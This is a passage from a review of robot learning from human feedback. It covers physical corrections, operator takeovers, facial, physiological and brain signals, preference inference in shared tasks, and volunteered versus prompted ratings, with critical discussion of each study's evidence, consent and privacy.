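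*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) describes a 2020 proposal by Bobu and colleagues that the robot should estimate how confident it can be that its current model explains a correction. If someone pushes hard in a direction that improves none of the features the robot knows about, it can then give the push little weight. It still won't know that the problem was, say, speed, so it would have to ask or let the person demonstrate.

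Accidental contact causes a different problem because the update treats the corrected path as better than the planned one. A person who bumps the robot's arm while reaching for a glass therefore changes the weights too. Losey and colleagues' full model would keep a probability for every possible set of weights, but they use a single best estimate because the full calculation is too slow during contact.

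A simpler precaution would be for the robot to stay uncertain only about whether the push was deliberate. If it gives this a probability of 70%, it could raise the weight by 0.105 instead of 0.15 and wait for more evidence. Suppose a second push in the same direction follows 80% of deliberate pushes and 10% of accidental ones. Feeling a second push would then raise the probability to 95%.

A push made in fear is harder to interpret. It is good evidence that the person feels unsafe and wants the arm away at that moment, but poor evidence of the route they would choose when calm, because a startled person pushes in whichever direction is quickest and as hard as the fright makes them. The update is based only on the force, so it cannot distinguish the immediate wish for distance from a preference about the route. A cautious designer could make the arm back away at once and postpone any lasting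 change until the person has calmed down.

### Corrections, demonstrations and comparisons together

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tried to do without a list of features. Their robot uses a group of neural networks to learn a reward from three kinds of feedback. A person can guide the arm through a whole task to show the outline, correct part of its motion to fix a detail, or rank several attempts to show which went well.

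To use all three, the program generates slightly altered versions of any movement the person provides and trains the networks to score the person's version higher. It then searches for the highest-scoring path, which avoids a long period of trial and error next to a person. When the robot asks the person to rank attempts, it chooses the ones whose order should reduce its uncertainty most.

In the paper's example, a person teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg at the right angle, so the lesson is again about doing the task correctly. Participants in the user study preferred this robot to others that learned by imitation, and its movements matched the intended tasks better.

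A method that drops the list of features can still miss information. In the chair example, the networks score the positions of the joints and objects, and a network that receives only positions cannot learn that the arm was too fast or that a shoulder hurt. The method also assumes that the person's movement is better than similar ones. This is plausible for a factory worker with a steady hand, but a patient with a tremor might prefer an altered version to their own movement.

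### People correct good and bad robots differently

Learning methods usually assume that people intervene when the robot is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each of their 60 participants watched a robot arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. The robot's plan would succeed in 75% of the trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. In the remaining trials, the arm would head for a hole of the wrong colour or miss the holes altogether unless the person moved it.

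The researchers also varied how easy the motion was to read. Predictable motion took a short, efficient route. Legible motion exaggerated its direction early on to show which hole the arm was heading for, and illegible motion first headed towards the wrong places. Ten people experienced each combination of competence and motion. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed fixed plans and everyone received the full payment.

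The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes pass, but the opposite happened.

| | Usually succeeds | Usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path left at the first correction, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |
| Path left at the first correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |

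Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, which is evidence against tiredness as the explanation, even though those watching the poor robot had about twice as many corrections to make.

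Legible motion did not significantly change how accurately people intervened, but with only ten people per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The timing results are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

The results matter for robots that count silence as approval. The robot that usually failed had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. People left about 5 of the failures and nearly all of the successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the trials in which nobody intervened were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and they advise designers to be more wary of silence when a robot is highly competent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other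 rates in their paper, which suggest that silence is least reliable when the robot is bad.

A robot that has just begun to learn usually performs badly, so it would be unwise to treat a lack of feedback as approval at that stage. Participants in this experiment were correcting a shape on its way to the wrong hole, and patients might respond to pain quite differently. But if patients also give a clumsy robot the benefit of the doubt, they will complain least about its mistakes when it makes the most of them.

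### The moments before a correction

The time at which somebody intervenes also contains information, and Wang tried to use it by turning corrections into comparisons. The data were 876 corrections from the experiment with the coloured shapes. (Wang puts the number of participants at 120, while the paper on the experiment reports 60.)

One set of comparisons covers the movement after the person stepped in. The program pairs 30 points on the corrected path with 30 on the path the robot would have taken, and treats each corrected point as better than its counterpart. This assumes only that the correction improved on the plan, not that it was the best possible movement.

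Another set of comparisons covers the moments before the correction. Each moment is ranked above the next, on the assumption that the person found the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they intervened. A variant allows the behaviour to improve to a peak before it declines. In both cases, a neural network uses a choice model to learn a value for each moment from the comparisons.

Comparisons from after the correction were particularly good for working out which position the person was aiming for. Those from before it were better for predicting how soon the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 in one set of runs. A model that combined the two sets of comparisons did well on both tasks, and about equally well with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

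Wang tested all this on recorded data, and no robot changed its behaviour as a result. The timing predictions also used only trials in which somebody intervened. They show that the program can estimate when a correction will come, but not that it can tell whether one will come at all. A robot that slowed down whenever the program predicted a correction might therefore slow down far too often.

Training also required the right answer, which the program could supply because it knew where each shape belonged. Nobody has an equivalent answer for comfort. Assuming a steady decline might suit an arm that presses harder and harder on a sore shoulder, but not a sudden pinch, where the moments before the complaint were pleasant.

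### Takeovers in the training of large robot policies

Some recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations. When the robot makes a mistake during use, an operator can take over and finish the task, and engineers can then train the model on the recording.

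In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a robot on both the operator's takeover and the mistake that led to it. They label the operator's actions as desirable and the robot's last 10 actions before the takeover as undesirable. The method does not need a good and a bad action from exactly the same situation. Such pairs would be hard to collect because a robot that has dropped something, for example, cannot return to the moment before.

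Training then changes how likely the model is to choose each action. For an undesirable action, the program increases the quantity

s(z − ln(new probability / old probability))

where s is the logistic function from the choice model and z measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. Take z as 0 for simplicity. If the new model is as likely as the old one to repeat the mistake, the quantity is 0.5, and if it is half as likely, the quantity rises to 0.67. For desirable actions the sign inside the brackets changes, so the program makes them more likely. It gives extra weight to desirable actions that the model predicts badly and to mistakes that the model is still close to repeating.

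In four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 48%. Xia and colleagues also collected 20 recordings of a real arm trying to fit a square part onto a peg while an operator could step in. They tested the arm 20 times under ordinary conditions and 20 times each with a new peg position, a new background and a new peg colour. Across the 80 attempts, successes rose from 25 to 45. A model that only imitated the recordings succeeded 22 times, so the method made much better use of the takeovers.

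The operators took over because the robot was failing at its task. They controlled the arm with a hand-held device, and the arm was not handling anyone, so their takeovers contain no information about discomfort.

Using the method for discomfort would require different labels. Xia and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at 20 actions a second, so 10 actions last half a second. If a patient put up with a painful grip for ten seconds before pressing stop, the program would label only the last half second as undesirable and count the rest as good behaviour.

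MEReQ, a related method, keeps an existing policy and uses interventions to learn a residual reward, the difference between what the policy already optimizes for and what the person wants. If a policy already carries a cup to the right place but too close to somebody's head, the residual reward has to represent only the missing preference for distance. This should take fewer interventions than relearning the whole task. The person who intervenes is an expert watching the policy, so here too the feedback is about how to do the task, not how contact feels. If a patient intervened instead, the residual reward could include discomfort, but it would be mixed with the patient's other reasons for intervening.

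GRAPE also trains large robot policies on preferences, but people do not supply them. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks important points in the scene, and a program scores each attempt on whether it succeeded and how well it met constraints based on those points. Designers can address physical safety by choosing constraints that favour fewer collisions, but the scores don't measure whether anyone felt safe or comfortable. Xia and colleagues say that GRAPE needs paired attempts under the same conditions, which they consider infeasible in the real world. Matching the conditions would be even harder with a patient, who would remember the first attempt and might be sore from it.

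A policy can get better at its task without getting better at doing it the way someone wants. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately in 312 simulated tasks, for example by checking whether a robot put a mug on the table and whether it kept away from a particular area. Current vision-language-action models struggled to follow preferences given only in the written instruction, but they could learn them from demonstrations. Adding demonstrations without any preference to the training helped the models keep more of their general ability, but it could make them worse at learning preferences about motion, such as speed and distance, which matter most to someone sitting next to the arm.

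Higher success rates are therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe or pleasant to be near. Kim and colleagues count better alignment as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to a reduction in hazards, and they find little evidence so far for safety that comes from the policy itself. Takeovers could provide such evidence if operators recorded why they took over. Currently, a takeover gets the same label whether the part was slipping or the arm was about to hit someone's hand.

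## Learning from gaze, faces, body signals and brain signals

To find out why somebody took over, engineers would have to ask, and answering is extra work for someone who is already busy or has a robot arm touching them. Unintended signals take almost no effort to give, because people frown, stiffen, look away and sweat around robots whether or not anyone is measuring these reactions. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, describes these as signals that people "leak", and argues that robots can use them to learn more without increasing the effort of teaching.

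The designer has to turn a measured reaction into a judgement about something the robot did. Suppose a patient's pulse rises by ten beats a minute while a robot arm washes their shoulder. The designer needs reasons to believe that the robot caused the rise, that the current wipe caused it rather than the previous one, and that the patient disliked the wipe. Even then, the faster pulse does not show whether the patient felt unsafe, was in pain or had expected the arm to go somewhere else.

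### Reading comfort from movements and looks

Mitsunaga and colleagues (2008) built an early robot that learned from a person's small body signals. It adjusted how close it stood to the person, how often it met their eyes, and the speed and timing of its movements. It treated looking at the robot as a sign of comfort and moving about as a sign of discomfort. The researchers concluded from a pilot study with 12 people that the robot could adapt to individual preferences.

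The robot used policy gradient learning, which tries small variations on the current behaviour and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In simplified form, the rule for each setting is

new setting = old setting + step × (average reward with the setting raised − average reward with it lowered)

In an invented example, the robot's reward is the share of the time that the person looks at it, minus the distance in metres that the person shifts. The robot starts 1 metre away and tries standing at 0.9 and 1.1 metres. At 1.1 metres, the person looks at it 70% of the time and shifts by 0.2 metres, for a reward of 0.5. At 0.9 metres, the person looks at it 50% of the time and shifts by 0.4 metres, for a reward of 0.1. The robot multiplies the difference between the rewards, 0.4, by a step size of 0.25, and so moves 0.1 metres farther from its starting point, to 1.1 metres from the person.

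This works only for people who look at a robot when they are at ease and fidget when they are not. A shy person may look away even when comfortable, and the robot will keep trying to fix a problem that does not exist. A frightened person may freeze and stare at the robot. If someone does this when the robot comes within 0.9 metres, they look at it 100% of the time and do not move, which gives the highest possible reward, 1, so the robot would learn to stand where it frightens them.

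### Faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to learn what facial reactions mean rather than assuming that a smile is praise. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew roughly what each event was worth to the person whose face they were recording.

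Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces beside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. On average they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and only the best of them, at about 78%, did significantly better than chance. Faces therefore contain some information about what people think of a robot's behaviour, but most people find it hard to extract. Observers similarly missed many of the moments that the Hertfordshire volunteers marked with a slider.

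The network received facial muscle movements and head motion from a stretch of video around each event, because people react both in anticipation and after a delay. A robot using it therefore has to wait until that stretch ends to interpret the event. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings it had not been trained on, which came from the same 17 people.

It also worked to some extent with new people. Ten of them watched the taxi while the program updated its estimate of the ranking from their faces and adjusted the taxi's driving to match. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one driving at random, which is a low bar. In seven, the program ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving. Two of the six possible rankings, those that put passengers first, lead to it, so guessing would probably have been right in about three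 sessions.

In another test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. The network's scores, averaged over the observers, ranked eight recorded movements roughly by success, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where chance is 0. Cui and colleagues thus tested the network on new people and on a new task, but separately. A care robot would need it to handle both at once, and to work from one patient's face instead of an average over many.

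Smiles are particularly hard to interpret because, as Cui and colleagues note, they can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Their observers sat in an isolated room with money at stake and had little reason to be polite, but a patient may smile to reassure the nurse or to get through an embarrassing wash. The researchers left the robot's actions out of the network's input so that they could reuse the network on other tasks. It therefore cannot discount a smile that appears while the robot is gripping someone too hard.

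The observers also had nothing to do except watch, whereas a patient who frowns during a bath may be reacting to something else, such as a message from their bank. Candon (2026) tried to use more of the setting, and reports that models with this context predicted people's preferences more accurately. Candon also introduced REACT, a database that pairs people's reactions with their deliberate evaluations in two kinds of interaction. Researchers can use such recordings to check whether people's facial expressions match their evaluations.

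### Heart rate and skin conductance

Skin conductance is how easily a tiny current passes through the skin. It rises when people sweat, typically one to three seconds after something arouses them. In two seconds, a robot arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels half a metre, so the robot may link the response to the wrong part of its movement. Skin conductance and heart rate rise with both pleasant and unpleasant excitement, so neither shows which one the person felt.

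*ROS 4 healthcare* (2026) describes a powered wheelchair that adjusts its speed to the user's heart rate. The paper acknowledges that a raised heart rate can come from physical effort, posture, complicated surroundings or anxiety. Slowing down is sensible if the user is tired, but if their heart is racing because they are halfway across a busy road, it keeps them there longer. Tusseyeva and colleagues slowed a robot arm in the same way, and this did not make people feel safer.

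Heart rate can also be an unreliable signal for one person even when the group average changes. In *Tactile regulation with pocket-sized robots* (2026), 18 children held a small robot for two minutes while it interacted with them through touch and for two minutes while it was passive. Their heart rate was 3.37 beats a minute lower on average with the active robot, a statistically significant difference, but the standard deviation of the difference was 5.48. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 27% of children would have a higher heart rate with the active robot. The study is decent evidence that the robot calms children as a group, but a robot that judged from the direction of the change whether a particular child liked it would often be wrong.

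*Transforming neurophysiological data into measurable stress metric* (2026) lists other reasons for factory workers to be tense: closeness to the robot, the strain of watching it constantly, fear of a malfunction and the need to keep up with it. Slowing the robot might help a worker who cannot keep up, but would do little for one who fears a malfunction. Researchers therefore often combine sensors with questionnaires. *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* (2026), for example, pairs physiological measurements with ratings of workload, stress, trust and attitudes to robots. The questionnaires help researchers interpret the measurements afterwards, but a robot that has to react during the task can use only the sensor data.

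### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

When people notice a mistake, the voltage on their scalp changes in a characteristic way called an error-related potential. Electrodes can pick it up in an electroencephalogram (EEG) without the person having to do anything. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that the signal begins with a dip about 80 milliseconds after an error in a choice task, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. This response is much faster than sweating, so the robot can more easily work out which action the person was reacting to.

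Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this signal as a robot's only source of reward. At first, the robot had no link between hand gestures and actions. After each gesture it moved left, right or forward, and received a reward of 0 if a program detected the error signal and 1 if it did not. The program had learned to detect the signal from people who only watched a robot make mistakes. Seven people taught a simulated robot and seven taught a real one, and the real robot learned the right action for each gesture.

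Detection was good, with a balanced accuracy of 91% in simulation and 90% with the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors detected and the share of correct actions recognised as correct, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. In most of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the robot made errors on 20% to 35% of trials, so a program that never detected an error would be right 65% to 80% of the time. The average accuracies in the review range from 54% to 87.2%, and the lower ones are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated them.

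As a robot makes fewer mistakes, even a good detector's error reports become less trustworthy. The table shows what share of detected errors would be real, assuming the detector is equally accurate for mistakes and correct actions.

| Balanced accuracy | Robot errs 30% of the time | Robot errs 11% of the time | Robot errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 53% | 16% |
| 70% | 50% | 22% | 5% |
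| 60% | 39% | 16% | 3% |

A robot can still learn from such signals by averaging them, because false alarms follow good and bad actions equally often, while real ones follow only bad actions. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes simulations in which signals with 60% accuracy cut the first attempt at a route from 80 steps to 20. In the live experiment with eight people, detection was about 60% accurate. At a balanced accuracy of 60%, the detector goes off after 60% of wrong moves and 40% of right ones, so the robot needs about 50 tries of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. That many wrong moves would do little harm on a screen, but they could hurt a patient if the robot were touching their skin. At 90%, one or two tries of each are enough.

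Detectors also work much better for some people than for others. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a detector on each of 12 people after training it on the other 11. It was usually 70% to 90% accurate, but for some people it was barely better than chance. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020) calls this variation a well-known problem. A clinic would therefore have to test the detector on each patient before relying on it.

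The researchers then used the signals to train a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward. A third arm, trained only with a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, never succeeded. The paper calls the first two results comparable, which understates the 15-point gap between them.

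The brain recordings came from an older dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, probably from the experiment in which people guessed which way a robot would turn its head. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) gives the detection accuracy in that experiment as 69%. Nobody watched the arm itself, so the simulation presumably had to determine when to replay an error signal. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn from noisy signals, but not that the arm learned how anyone wanted it to move.

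*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also used detectors trained on earlier recordings, and found that a robot arm learned faster when reaching past obstacles. The results depended on how heavily the brain signal was weighted in the reward. The best-performing weight sped up learning for every participant, but a designer would have to choose a weight before knowing which one performs best.

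Achanccaray and colleagues report that, in live studies of gesture learning, how well the robot learned correlated with how well the program detected errors, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Kim, Shin and Lee suggest instead that even weak detectors are good enough. The live results deserve more weight, because the people in those studies were reacting to the robot that was learning.

The error signal also weakens when people are distracted or bored. In one of the reviewed studies, people guided a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their brain response to an unexpected stop was smaller when the workload was high. In another, the response shrank as people got bored. A robot that treats the absence of an error signal as full reward, as the gesture robot did, can therefore mistake distraction or boredom for approval.

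Another difficulty is that the signal marks an event as unexpected or wrong, which is different from unpleasant. A patient who has learned that the arm always presses too hard may show no error signal when it does so again, while one who expects a painful grip may show one when the grip is gentle.

Some researchers have considered using this brain signal to trigger an emergency stop. A study in the review recorded people's brain activity while a robot arm crushed or dropped objects or moved unexpectedly, and found that analysing 250 milliseconds of it worked best. An arm moving at 0.75 metres per second travels 19 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. The detector would also miss some accidents. Unlike the detector, a force limit built into the arm does not depend on a person noticing the danger.

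### Preferences inferred from shared work

People's actions also show what they want. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people making pizzas with a robot that fetched the ingredients. If someone with cheese and sauce in front of them adds the cheese first, they probably want cheese under the sauce, and the robot should fetch the cheese first next time.

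The method extends the earlier choice model from two options to all the actions available to the person at that moment:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × reward)

The reward includes progress on the pizza and the person's preferences. β is larger for people who act more consistently on their preferences. The robot can also learn from approval and disapproval buttons.

The inference depends on two assumptions. The first is that roles are fixed, with the robot fetching and the person assembling. The second is that the same preference weights apply to both, so preferences inferred from the person's actions are assumed to hold for the robot's actions too. If someone gets up to fetch the olives because the arm is slow, the model does not include fetching among the person's actions, so it cannot learn that the slowness bothered them.

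In simulation, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with actions and buttons combined, compared with 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The results with 21 people, most of them students, were less clear.

| Feedback used | Error in the estimated preferences | Robot choices that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
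| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts than actions and buttons together, so it is unclear how much the buttons added. The researchers did the learning afterwards from recordings, so no participant experienced a robot that had adapted to them. Participants had also picked their preference from a prepared set.

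It is reasonable to assume that people want a robot to add pizza toppings in the same order they would, but the same assumption is much less reasonable for touch. People who scrub their own backs hard may want a robot to be far gentler, because when they scrub themselves they can feel what they are doing and stop at once. A patient who always reaches with the left arm may have a painful right shoulder. A robot that copied this apparent preference would hand them everything on the left without learning about the pain.

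### Separating the robot from everything else

A robot can test whether it caused a reaction by repeating what it did. If a door slams while a robot arm is wiping someone's leg, their pulse may jump, and the robot may wrongly attribute the jump to the wiping. But the next ten wipes will pass without a slam, so averaging the pulse readings across wipes will soon correct the mistake.

Repeating a behaviour does not help a robot tell whether it caused a person's reaction if another possible cause is present every time. Suppose a robot helps a patient practise standing up, and their heart rate rises every time because standing is hard work. Each repeat raises the robot's estimate that its help is stressful, and if it responds by doing more of the lifting, the patient gets less exercise. The robot could instead compare fast and slow lifts in random order. If heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute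 with fast lifts and 12 with slow ones, the effort common to both cannot explain the difference of 8. The difference still does not prove fear, since standing up faster may take more effort.

Politeness and freezing are even harder to handle, because they recur with the robot's behaviour and make discomfort look like comfort. A patient who smiles through every uncomfortable wipe seems to approve each time. More data of this kind would only increase the robot's confidence in a wrong estimate, so the designer needs other evidence, such as an answer to a direct question.

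Until that evidence is available, the robot could respond to an unintended signal as it would to a frightened push, by slowing down briefly without changing what it has learned, unless it is holding someone up and a pause would be dangerous.

### Consent and privacy

Cui and colleagues wanted natural reactions rather than deliberate messages, so they told participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and explained the rest afterwards. Outside a laboratory, a patient should know that the robot is learning from their face, but a patient who knows this may start making faces at it on purpose, and a network trained on unguarded reactions may misread those expressions.

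Some people would manipulate a robot through their reactions for their own benefit. Cui and colleagues warn that this could happen to a hospital robot that tries to move through busy corridors without causing disruption. A person who scowled whenever the robot came near could teach it to take a route that is worse for everybody else.

They also warn that others could use the same technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, infer their beliefs about sensitive topics and make the messages more persuasive. A care robot could easily collect such data, since it may spend hours in a bedroom with a camera pointed at someone's face while the television is on. Using the video only to adjust the robot and then deleting it would reduce the risk, but the patient would have to trust the manufacturer to do so.

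It is also harder for people to withhold these signals than to leave a button unpressed. They can keep a straight face for a while, but they cannot hold back a pulse or an error-related potential. Being measured can also be unpleasant, and Achanccaray and colleagues list performance monitoring among the sources of psychological pressure on people who work with robots. If a worker's heart beat faster because a sensor was recording it, the signal would reflect the worker's reaction to the sensor rather than to the robot's behavior.

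Cui and colleagues caution that a network can work less well for groups that are scarce in its training data. Parkinson's disease and some strokes reduce facial movement, so a network trained on healthy volunteers could mistake a patient's discomfort for calm. Such patients would give up as much privacy as everyone else but get a robot that is worse at recognizing how they feel.

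## Feedback the user volunteers and feedback the robot asks for

A patient whose face barely moves can still say that a wipe hurts, either unprompted (user-initiated feedback) or when the robot asks (system-initiated feedback). Asking interrupts the person, and the answer concerns a moment that the designer chose. Waiting for comments avoids the interruption, but the designer has to decide what it means when the person says nothing.

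### Sorting crates beside a robot

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared volunteered and requested feedback in virtual reality. Forty-eight people wearing headsets sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought the crates, carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt and crossed the paths of two other robots on the way. To prevent collisions, it stopped when it came within a metre of anyone.

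Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or thumbs down. One group could open the question at any time by pressing a button. For the other group, the question appeared after every third crate that reached the conveyor belt.

| | Volunteered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 21 |
| Ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
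| Share of ratings that were positive | 78% | 93% |
| Negative ratings per person (rough estimate) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last row is the product of the averages in the two rows above it. The volunteers gave far fewer ratings but probably almost twice as many negative ones, which are the ones that would lead a robot to change something.

Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues then estimated how closely the ratings followed these answers. If p is the probability of a thumbs up, their model is, in simplified form,

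ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × perceived safety

where b is the strength of the link. In the prompted group b was 0.07, so people who had felt unsafe gave almost as many thumbs up as people who had felt safe. Among the volunteers it was about 1.07. The difference is 1.0, with a 95% credible interval of 0.13 to 1.9, which means that the model gives a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range.

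Suppose a user who volunteers feedback gives a thumbs up 78% of the time. According to the model, a similar user who felt one unit less safe on the paper's scale would do so 55% of the time. With the same drop in perceived safety, a user prompted for feedback would give a thumbs up about 93% of the time.

### Problems with the comparison

The interval is so wide that volunteering feedback could strengthen the link barely at all or enormously. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the model accounts for lasting differences between people only through their questionnaire scores. It therefore treats five thumbs up from one cheerful person much like five independent answers.

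The prompts differed from the volunteered ratings in timing as well as in who started them. They appeared just as the robot had finished a job, which Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged a positive answer. They could also miss trips on which the robot came too close. If that happened on three of 27 trips, a prompt after every third trip would follow only one of those three on average, whereas a volunteer could comment on all of them. To find out whether asking is itself the problem, researchers would need a third group prompted immediately after the robot had passed close to them.

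The question's wording may also have kept participants from reporting discomfort. The safety stop prevented every collision, so a participant could reasonably call the distance "sufficient" even if it had made them nervous. The question also covered the robot's distance from the other two robots, which has little to do with the participant's own safety and doesn't directly concern comfort.

Four more people completed the session without giving any feedback, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded them. The paper does not report which group they were in, but it was probably the one left to volunteer feedback, since people in the other group were prompted for it. If all four were in the volunteering group, about 15% of the people who were free to comment never did. A robot that relied on volunteered feedback would have learned nothing from them, so excluding them makes volunteering look more dependable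 than it was.

The paper concludes that prompting produced more data without extra effort, because the analysis found no credible difference in mental workload. But the estimated difference was −0.15, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with a noticeable difference in either direction. If each rating takes the same time, nine ratings also take about 75% longer than five.

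The experiment by Coroiu and colleagues offers some evidence that volunteered ratings reflect how safe people feel, but none that they reflect physical danger. The researchers nevertheless suggest that volunteered ratings were more sensitive to danger than prompted ones. They measured danger as one divided by the time to collision in seconds, so a robot two seconds from hitting someone scores 0.5 and a robot half a second away scores 2. For each rating, they used the highest score in the five seconds before the question opened. In the prompted group, thumbs up became slightly less common as danger to the participant increased, with a slope of −0.11. The volunteers' slope was 0.16 higher, or about +0.05, so their ratings hardly changed with danger and, if anything, became more positive as it increased. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that either group's ratings tracked danger to the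 participant.

The robot did not learn from the ratings, because the software that steered it did not use them. The participants worked at the institute that ran the study, part of the German Aerospace Center, and knew that a virtual robot could not hurt them. The result is still a good reason to let people comment whenever they like, but a weaker reason to stop asking for feedback, since better-timed questions might have worked much better.

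### How seldom researchers measure perceived safety

In the same paper, Coroiu and colleagues review earlier research on robots that learn from human feedback. They searched one database for work published between 2020 and 2025 and found 199 records. They kept 20, all of which involved real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Ten of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants. Coroiu and colleagues name five larger studies, but note that the participants in these studies did not represent the people who would use the robots.

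Researchers most often measured how satisfied people were, how hard they had to think and how much feedback they gave. According to the review, only one study measured perceived safety and only one measured trust. The count for perceived safety seems slightly low, because the review includes the work of Marta and colleagues on shields built from ratings of perceived safety, and the experiment cites that work as a precedent for its own measure. Even so, studies have rarely checked whether the people giving feedback felt safe, although the field often presents human feedback as a way to make robots safer.

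*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes, 2022), one of the 20 studies, let customers train a robot waiter. The researchers first trained the robot on an online crowd's judgements about how a waiter should approach a customer and where it should stand. The robot then adapted to each customer, using either facial expressions or spoken comments as its reward. Twenty-one people tried both adaptive versions, one with only the crowd's training, and one that acted at random. They found both adaptive versions more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and thought these robots stood in more appropriate places.

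A year later, two of the researchers reported in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023) that customers preferred the version that learned from speech, and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. That rating was almost guaranteed, because the study's supplementary data show that speech changed the robot's behaviour only in that version. The overall preference is better evidence that a robot waiter should listen to its customers as well as watch their faces. However, the researchers did not test a robot that did both, and customers' liking for where a robot stands does not show that they feel safe or comfortable with it there.

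An even simpler way to volunteer feedback is a button that makes the robot plan again. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a waiter robot with and without such a button. It is designed to verify that simple interactions do not give people a bad impression, for example by making them anxious. As with workload, finding no difference between the two versions would show this only if the experiment were large enough to rule out a difference that matters.

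### Reminding people to comment

A robot can remind people that they are free to comment, which is a middle option between waiting silently and demanding an answer. Candon tested reminders with 71 people who played the video game Space Invaders next to Nao, a small humanoid robot that controlled its own spaceship. Players could press one key for "good job" and another for "bad job" while playing. They knew that their feedback would not change the robot during the session but would improve it later.

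Each person played six games, and the robot gave one reminder in the third and one in the fourth. In both games, its spaceship crossed to the player's side of the screen to help. Half the players heard the reminder before the first crossing and half afterwards. The wording also varied, with some players hearing that feedback would make the robot "a better player" and others that it would make the two of them "a better team".

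Players who heard the early reminder pressed a feedback key 3.7 times on average in the next ten seconds, compared with 2.0 times after the late one. They also responded sooner, after 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4. Candon had expected the late reminder to get the quicker response, since players would already have seen something to comment on. The early one may have worked better because it drew their attention to an upcoming change.

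The two timing groups already differed in how often they gave feedback during the first two games, before anyone had heard a reminder. Candon adjusted for four characteristics that accounted for this gap, such as how much feedback people gave in the tutorial, but identified them only after noticing it. The size of the timing effect is therefore uncertain. It is easier to believe that reminders have some effect. The late group averaged 1.1 presses during the ten seconds in which the early group was responding to its reminder. This rose to 2.0 once the late group heard its own reminder, although the robot's behaviour had also changed by then.

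The effect was short-lived. Neither timing nor wording significantly changed the amount of feedback over whole games, and people responded less to the second reminder (2.4 presses in ten seconds) than to the first (3.3). Patients might soon ignore a reminder that a care robot repeated at every wash.

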